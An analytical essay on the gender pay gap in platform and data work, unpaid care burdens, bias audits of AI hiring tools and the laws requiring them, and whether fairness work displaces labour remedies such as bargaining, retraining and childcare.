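Women can earn less than men even on a platform that gives clients no chance to discriminate. In *The Gender Wage Gap in an Online Labour Market*, Adams-Prassl, Hara and colleagues (2023) examined 1.6 million tasks that 1,805 people completed on Mechanical Turk between 2015 and 2017. Clients saw only an identification code, not the worker's name or sex. Women and men chose similar tasks at similar prices and completed about the same number each month, but women earned 20% less per hour.

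Adams-Prassl and colleagues calculated the hourly pay for each task as:

hourly pay = price of the task / time between accepting and submitting it

If a task pays 10 cents, someone who finishes it in 60 seconds earns $6.00 an hour. Someone who takes 75 seconds earns $4.80, 20% less, although the client pays both the same rate per task.

The women were slower largely because they had more interruptions. People get faster when they do many similar tasks in a row, but women took longer breaks between tasks and completed fewer in one sitting. In a follow-up survey, the pay gap appeared only among workers with children.

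This comes close to a direct test of the claim that women can lose out even when nobody treats them differently from men. But the study covered only workers who had chosen to install a program that tracked their earnings, and the researchers inferred their sex from their first names. Berg and colleagues, who asked people to report their own earnings and hours, also found that women earned less on most platforms in 2017. But after they accounted for characteristics such as education and experience, most of these gaps were not statistically significant.

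Evidence from other kinds of platform work is similar. Adams-Prassl and colleagues cite research that found female Uber drivers in the United States earned 4% to 7% less per hour than men. More than a third of that gap arose because men had more driving experience on the platform, and over a quarter because women and men drove in different places. *Gender and Careers in Platform-Mediated Work* (2025), a long-term study of 105 Upwork freelancers, also discusses motherhood and introduces the term "platform-mediated motherhood penalty".

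### The third shift

Tubaro and colleagues surveyed more than 900 people on a French platform in 2018 and 2019 and interviewed about 70 of them. Women and men spent about the same time each week on the platform's tasks, but the women did on average 70 minutes more housework a day.

Most of this gap was between parents. Mothers did 104 minutes more than fathers, while women without children did only 12 minutes more than men without children. Mothers of three or more children did 68 minutes more than mothers of one or two, but fathers did about the same amount however many children they had. The sample was not unusual for France, where a 2010 national survey found a gap of 78 minutes a day.

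Tubaro and colleagues call the platform work a "third shift" because many of the women did it on top of a paid job and the housework. They logged on more often than men but for shorter periods, fitting tasks into breaks in the day. One, an engineer raising three children alone, earned 80 to 100 euros a month on several platforms, often doing tasks after dinner while watching television. In the ILO survey, women with children under six still averaged almost 20 hours of crowd work a week, and 36% of them worked at night.

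Working in short sessions makes it harder to earn more. A worker with 15 spare minutes will probably take whatever task is available rather than search for better-paid ones or ask other workers for advice, as she could with a free evening. Caring for others also weakens a woman's bargaining position, because she can't credibly threaten to take an office job if she can't leave the house. Clients can also replace her easily, since 88% of crowd workers want more work than they have.

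The same time pressure affects retraining. An extra 104 minutes a day comes to about 12 hours a week, enough for a six-hour evening course and six hours of study. These figures make it plausible that housework keeps some women from retraining, but they don't show how many gave up a course because of it.

Besides a lack of time, a lack of contacts in technology may keep women from better jobs. Women and men in the French survey had similar levels of education and basic digital skills. But when Tubaro and colleagues asked whether they knew anyone in each of eight technology occupations, women had contacts in 1.72 of them on average and men in 2.65. Such contacts can pass on advice and news of vacancies. The survey did not follow people over time, so it can't show how many moved from small tasks into technology careers, or whether contacts helped them do so.

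AI could help by reducing housework, but that would not necessarily change who does the rest. Tubaro and colleagues cite Ursula Huws, a researcher on digital labour, who found that digital technology had transformed domestic work without fundamentally changing how women and men divide it.

Suppose a mother does 240 minutes of housework a day and a father does 136, and AI cuts the time each task takes by a quarter. She saves 60 minutes and he saves 34, which narrows the gap between them from 104 minutes to 78. If he then leaves 20 minutes of his share to her, her saving falls to 40 minutes and the gap widens to 118.

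A change in the mother's paid work may do more to change how work at home is divided. In West Bengal, Ho and colleagues asked children whether their father had helped with cooking, cleaning or childcare during the month of the job. In families where the mother had received no job offer, 58% said he had helped at least a little. The share was 9 percentage points higher in families where the mother had received an offer. This evidence relies on children's reports over a short period, but it suggests that data work can sometimes weaken the division of labour that keeps women at home.

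### What a bias audit would find

Suppose a developer trains a speech-recognition model on the recordings from West Bengal. An auditor could compare the model's error rates for women's and men's voices, as Buolamwini and Gebru did for faces. If the error rate were higher for women, the cause might be too few recordings of women. The developer could then commission more, which would create work for women like those in the trial.

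The audit would not show what the women earned, how long they waited for tasks, or who looked after their children. A recording has the same effect on the model whether the speaker received one cent or one dollar for it. Auditing the platform's prices would not be enough, because prices on Mechanical Turk were equal and mothers still earned less. An auditor would have to compare hourly earnings and know which workers had children.

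The rules for checking data work could sometimes harm both the model and the workers. One example is the software that compares three people's answers and rejects the odd one out. Suppose a third of the workers are women, and that every woman finds a certain kind of message offensive while no man does. The client picks three workers at random for each message, and the majority decides the label.

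The women's view wins only when at least two of the three are women:

3 × (1/3)² × (2/3) + (1/3)³ = 7/27 ≈ 26%

A woman's answer loses when the other two workers are both men, which has a probability of (2/3)², or 44%, while a man's loses when the other two are both women, which has a probability of (1/3)², or 11%. On these messages, women would be four times as likely as men to lose their pay, although the software applies the same rule to everyone.

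Real disagreements are rarely this clear-cut, but when men and women did disagree, the model would learn mostly from the men's answers. An auditor who tested the model with enough women might notice that it missed messages they found offensive. The audit would not uncover the lost pay, which would appear only in the platform's records of rejected work.

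## Does work on bias displace action on jobs, pay and care?

Few bias-centred critics would deny that an audit is incomplete if it misses the pay women lose. Some of their opponents make the stronger claim that work on bias draws attention and money away from jobs, pay and care. This is much harder to prove than incompleteness, because they have to show that somebody would otherwise have done more about wages or childcare, not just name something that bias work leaves out.

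Suppose the insurance company spends $20,000 on an audit of its applicant ranking. The audit displaces retraining for its secretaries only if the company would otherwise have spent the money on that rather than kept it.

### The diversion argument

Powles and Nissenbaum made the best-known version of the accusation in 2018, in *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence*. "Bias is real," they wrote, "but it's also a captivating diversion." Nissenbaum had co-written the 1996 paper on bias in computer systems, so she was criticising a field she had helped to start.

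They objected first that bias has social causes, so computing can't solve it. They also argued that reducing bias can do harm, for example when better recognition of dark-skinned women's faces makes them easier to surveil. Their most serious objection was that the debate about bias displaces larger questions, such as who pays for AI, who profits from it, and whether anyone should build a particular system at all.

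Powles and Nissenbaum also explained why companies might welcome the debate, calling an admission of bias a "strategic concession". A company that promises to reduce bias makes the problems with its product look manageable, and people stop asking whether it should sell the product. Since nobody can remove bias completely, the company can keep presenting small improvements as victories. Powles and Nissenbaum mentioned job losses only in passing, as another harm that people come to accept for the sake of innovation. The claim that bias work displaces action on women's jobs therefore extends their argument.

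Insurers used a similar tactic in the 1970s, according to research by Rodrigo Ochigame that Weinberg (2022) summarises in *Rethinking Fairness*. American civil rights and feminist activists objected to insurers setting prices by risk group. Insurers replied that "actuarial fairness" was a complex technical matter, which moved the argument from whether they should classify people this way to whether their predictions were accurate.

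### Narayanan's category error

Narayanan thinks asking whether an algorithm is fair is a category error, because fairness belongs to the whole decision-making process and an algorithm is only one part of it. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for defendants awaiting trial, white defendants benefited more than Black ones. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties responded to the scores by becoming more lenient, while judges in racially mixed cities changed less. The scores were no more biased than the judges had been, and nobody could have predicted the result by testing the algorithm alone.

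Narayanan calls fairness audits of hiring software "a bandage for a bandage". Many companies don't know how to identify good employees, and they buy software that hides the problem. An auditor then checks the software for bias. As far as he knows, no vendor has let independent auditors check whether its software predicts job performance. When German journalists tested one video-interview tool, adding a bookshelf to the background raised the candidate's score considerably.

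Narayanan would rather study what he calls algorithmic bureaucracies, meaning organisations that make decisions as well as the software they use. Researchers would then ask, for example, whether people can appeal, or whether a company would do better to advertise more widely than to adjust its model. But his essay is about decisions on individuals, so it offers little on a company that stops advertising secretarial posts.

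His best argument that work on bias displaces other action is political. Redistribution is a partisan subject in the United States, and treating it as a technical question of fairness lets experts avoid the public debate. He complains that fairness researchers have generally avoided trying to change public opinion. However, he says that redistributive policies are unpopular with Americans. If so, those policies might have failed even if nobody had done research on bias, and the research may have achieved something that voters would not have blocked.

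### What researchers study and who pays

Research on AI ethics has concentrated on fairness. In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) classified the papers from the main conference on algorithmic fairness between 2018 and 2021. Of these, 69% dealt with fairness and 17% with long-term impact, with some counted under both. They concluded that quantitative work on fairness was "displacing" discussion of policy and governance.

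Percentages can't establish that work on bias displaces action on jobs, pay and care. If 20 of a conference's 100 papers are on policy, and it then adds 100 papers on fairness, the share on policy falls from 20% to 10% even though the number of policy papers hasn't changed. Laufer and colleagues also found that papers on law, social science and ethics had become more common over the four years. And policy and governance are different subjects from jobs and pay.

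Other reviews give a different picture of what the field neglects. *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI* (2023) covered 164 papers from four conferences and recommended directing resources to topics beyond governance and fairness. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022) found that most papers at two conferences mentioned harm to particular groups only implicitly or not at all. If that is right, the field has neglected both women whom hiring software rejects and women whose jobs disappear.

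Research on labour grew during the same years. Rahman and Sultana (2025), in *Digital Labor*, found 143 papers on digital gig work published between 2015 and 2024. The fairness conference itself published a 2025 study of how scheduling software can comply with labour law (cited in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, 2026). Labour research might still have grown faster without competition from work on bias.

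Companies have paid for some of the fairness work. IBM and Google sponsored free software for measuring fairness, and Amazon joined the US National Science Foundation in a programme of research grants. Weinberg writes that the programme's explicit goal was to promote acceptance of AI, which is what Powles and Nissenbaum would expect. But it also funded her survey of the field's critics, and it seems unlikely that Amazon would otherwise have spent the money on research into collective bargaining.

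Campaigners' documents offer better evidence of displacement. Masikini and Modi (2025) wrote *Feminist Analysis of AI and Emerging Technology* for Women7, a group that advises the G7 governments on gender equality. Their summary lists six problems, including biased systems and the effect of automation on women's work, and six recommendations. One recommendation is to reduce bias, but none is directly about jobs, pay or care. The closest is a call for investment in digital skills.

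In June 2025 a New York City Council committee held a hearing on automation's effects on the city's workforce. Mayuga (2025), the head of the city's consumer and worker protection department, began her testimony with the law on bias audits. Her department enforces that law, so she had an ordinary reason to start there, even though it looks like a diversion.

### What the hiring laws have achieved

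That law, Local Law 144, took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial products. An employer that uses certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the auditor divides 40% by 50% and reports an "impact ratio" of 0.8 for women.

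The law sets no minimum ratio, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits*. An employer that published a ratio of 0.3 would have met its duty to publish, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

Missing data can also make a ratio misleading. Suppose another 60 men and 40 women applied without stating their sex, and the tool selected 30 of the men and 10 of the women. Across all applicants, it selected 80 of 160 men and 50 of 140 women, so the true ratio is 0.71, below the four-fifths threshold.

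Few employers have published audits or notices. Students working on *Null Compliance* checked 267 employers with jobs open in the city and found 14 audits and 12 notices, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. Gerchick and colleagues searched for over a year and found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The others didn't necessarily break the law, because employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether their software counts as an automated decision tool.

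Enforcement has also been poor. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review by New York State's Comptroller. The city had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 in the same set. Three quarters of test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. The city has agreed to make most of the changes the Comptroller recommended. It can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day.

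The law has nevertheless discouraged some employers from using the tools at all, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. This counts against the idea that attention to bias always makes AI easier to sell.

Other governments have postponed or weakened their rules:

- Illinois has prohibited AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions since January 2026, but had postponed its detailed rules on notifying employees as of June, as Cunningham and Witt (2026) report in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*.
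- Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before it took effect. The new one, which starts in January 2027, drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It concentrates on notice, records and human review, as Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* explains.
- Connecticut will require employers to give written notice from October 2027, but not to audit. Cunningham and Witt note that legislators removed a duty to tell people the main reasons for a decision against them.
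- The European Union has delayed the AI Act's rules for employment until December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

The European rules also cover software that allocates tasks, monitors workers or helps decide whom to dismiss, as DLA Piper's *The Digital AI Omnibus* explains. They will require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using such systems. The delay therefore affects labour protections as well as protections against bias. But the same amendments widened the legal grounds for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), so bias work got a small advantage.

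Several governments have retreated from laws on both bias and jobs. If bias laws were an easy way for companies to avoid stricter laws on jobs, governments would be likely to keep the bias laws while rejecting the stricter ones.

### Laws on redundancy and consultation

Many countries had redundancy laws long before they regulated AI. These laws give workers more influence over job losses than a bias audit does, but most apply only when an employer plans to dismiss people.

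| Rule | When it applies | What the employer must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU directive on collective redundancies | Planned dismissals reach a threshold, for example 20 within 90 days | Consult workers' representatives on avoiding or reducing them |
| US WARN Act | A larger employer plans a plant closure or mass layoff | Usually give 60 days' notice, with no duty to negotiate |
| German works council law | An employer plans to introduce AI at a workplace with a works council | Inform and consult the council, and get its agreement to systems that can monitor staff |
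| EU directive on platform work | A platform uses automated systems to monitor or manage workers | Explain the systems and have people review important decisions |

The first two would not help with the insurance company's twenty-five lost secretarial posts, because the company dismissed nobody. A German works council would at least learn of the plan before the company bought the software. The platform directive is relevant to people who label data online, but EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, so there is little experience of it yet.

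Labour law therefore has some of the same gaps as the law on bias, and the political-economy critic can't simply ask governments to enforce existing rules.

### Do the labour-side remedies work?

Many workers have no say over how their employer uses AI. In 2025 and 2026, the Australian Services Union, most of whose members are women, surveyed workers in the industries it covers. *Women at more risk of AI disruption at work* (Page, 2026) reports that AI use rose from 73% to 78.5% over the year. Only 32.5% of workplaces offered any training in it, and only 33.2% consulted staff. About 43% of the workers thought AI could make their job redundant within ten years.

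The union wants a national training programme, shorter working weeks, and changes to awards, which set the legal minimum pay and conditions for an Australian industry or occupation. It argues that when AI does the routine work, the judgement and teamwork that remain deserve better pay. The survey supports the union's claim that training is scarce, but doesn't show whether training saves jobs. Most of the evidence on training and other remedies comes from studies unrelated to AI.

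Collective bargaining can limit how employers use AI. After a 148-day strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a contract that stops Hollywood studios from requiring writers to use AI. But screenwriters are hard to replace. Payroll workers have less bargaining power because a company can send their work to an outside firm.

Giving workers a formal role in running a company may protect them less than supporters hope. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied a 1994 German reform that ended the requirement for worker seats on the boards of some new companies, and found that the companies with worker seats invested more than the others but paid about the same. Employee ownership has a more encouraging record on jobs. Fidan Ana Kurtulus and Douglas Kruse found that American companies with employee share ownership cut fewer jobs in two recessions, although companies that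 choose to share ownership may differ in other ways.

Retraining works best when it leads to specific vacancies. In randomised trials, several American programmes that selected applicants carefully and trained them for one industry raised participants' earnings by more than a tenth. Such programmes might suit a secretary who wants to move into healthcare administration, but they depend on employers who are hiring.

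There is good evidence that cheaper childcare increases mothers' employment. Quebec introduced childcare at five dollars a day in 1997, and Michael Baker, Jonathan Gruber and Kevin Milligan compared the province with the rest of Canada. Employment among mothers of young children in two-parent families rose by nearly eight percentage points more in Quebec than elsewhere. The researchers also found that children there became more anxious and aggressive, so the quality of care matters.

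Revaluing an occupation done mostly by women can raise pay quickly, but governments can withdraw labour remedies as easily as they can weaken laws on bias. In 2017 New Zealand settled a pay claim begun by the care worker Kristine Bartlett, and about 55,000 care workers, most of them women, received raises of 15% to 50%. In 2025 the country's parliament made such claims harder to bring and cancelled 33 pending ones.

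These studies measured what happened to people's jobs and earnings. The counts of New York's audits measure only whether employers complied, so they don't show whether the law has helped any women get jobs. On present evidence, childcare has a much better claim to public money than mandatory audits like New York's.

### What discrimination law can do now

The bias-centred critic can reply that a woman who has lost a promotion can't wait for a childcare system. If software rejected her because of her sex, she may already have a legal claim, and she doesn't need a union to bring it. That matters in the United States, where only about one worker in ten belongs to a union. In 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about rules that are neutral on paper but disadvantage one group. Individuals can still bring such cases.

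An applicant whom iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, had rejected applied again with a later date of birth and got an interview. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then sued, alleging that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. In 2023 the company agreed to pay $365,000. It had turned away more than 200 people, so the average payment would be less than $1,825.

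Such cases can also force companies to reveal how their systems work, though not reliably. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) classifies 39 employment cases by how much access people got to the evidence. It lists full access in the iTutorGroup case and partial access in the continuing case against Workday. Neither a union's complaint about scheduling software at the supermarket chain Kroger nor a case about women's pay at LinkedIn had won any access.

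Unions too have used discrimination law to protect the right to strike, a traditional labour concern. In Italy they challenged Deliveroo over software that gave riders a lower priority for future shifts if they missed one they had booked. The software applied the same rule whether a rider had overslept, fallen ill or gone on strike. At the end of 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that treating these absences alike was discriminatory.

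The Australian Services Union includes protection against bias in its plan, alongside training and shorter hours, and the ILO also recommends both kinds of measure. This poses a problem for the diversion argument, because the organisations with the strongest interest in jobs and pay don't treat bias as a distraction from them.

### Both sets of remedies in one payroll office

Suppose the insurance company's payroll office employs 16 women and four men as clerks, who each work 40 hours a week for $50,000 a year. An AI system that costs $60,000 a year could do 30% of their work, which would let the company run the office with 14 clerks. Cutting six salaries would save the company $240,000 a year after paying for the system.

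A bias-centred critic looks at how the company chooses the six people to dismiss. If managers use software that marks clerks down for taking time off to look after children, all six could be women. If sex played no part in the choice, about five of the six would be women and one would be a man. A fair choice therefore saves roughly one woman's job, but a man loses his instead and the company still dismisses six people.

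A political-economy critic is more interested in the 240 hours of work the system saves each week. The clerks' representatives could ask the company to use some of them to shorten the working week without cutting anyone's pay:

| Clerks kept | Hours a week each | Company's gain per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 40 | $240,000 |
| 17 | 33 | $90,000 |
| 20 | 28 | −$60,000 |

The company has no reason to buy the system if it has to keep all 20 clerks on these terms. It still gains if it keeps 17, and the clerks get seven hours a week back, which would help those with children most. If two clerks leave each year anyway, the company can reach 17 within two years without dismissing anyone. That protects the current clerks but means fewer openings for young women who might have joined the office.

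The clerks have the most bargaining power before the company signs the contract, so negotiations should start then. Training should also start early, and it should take place during paid hours so that clerks with children can attend. The company should check its selection software for bias before using it on anyone. That check would still be useful after a deal on jobs, for example if the company creates better-paid posts for people who correct the system's mistakes.

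If the clerks later win a raise because their remaining work is harder, they will face the same risk as the secretaries on $24 an hour, so they would need to negotiate over future software as well as pay.

The audit would displace action on jobs here if, for example, managers refused to discuss the six posts because an auditor had found the selection fair. The clerks could still use the audit's figures on hours, leave and promotion in their negotiations if the company has to share them.
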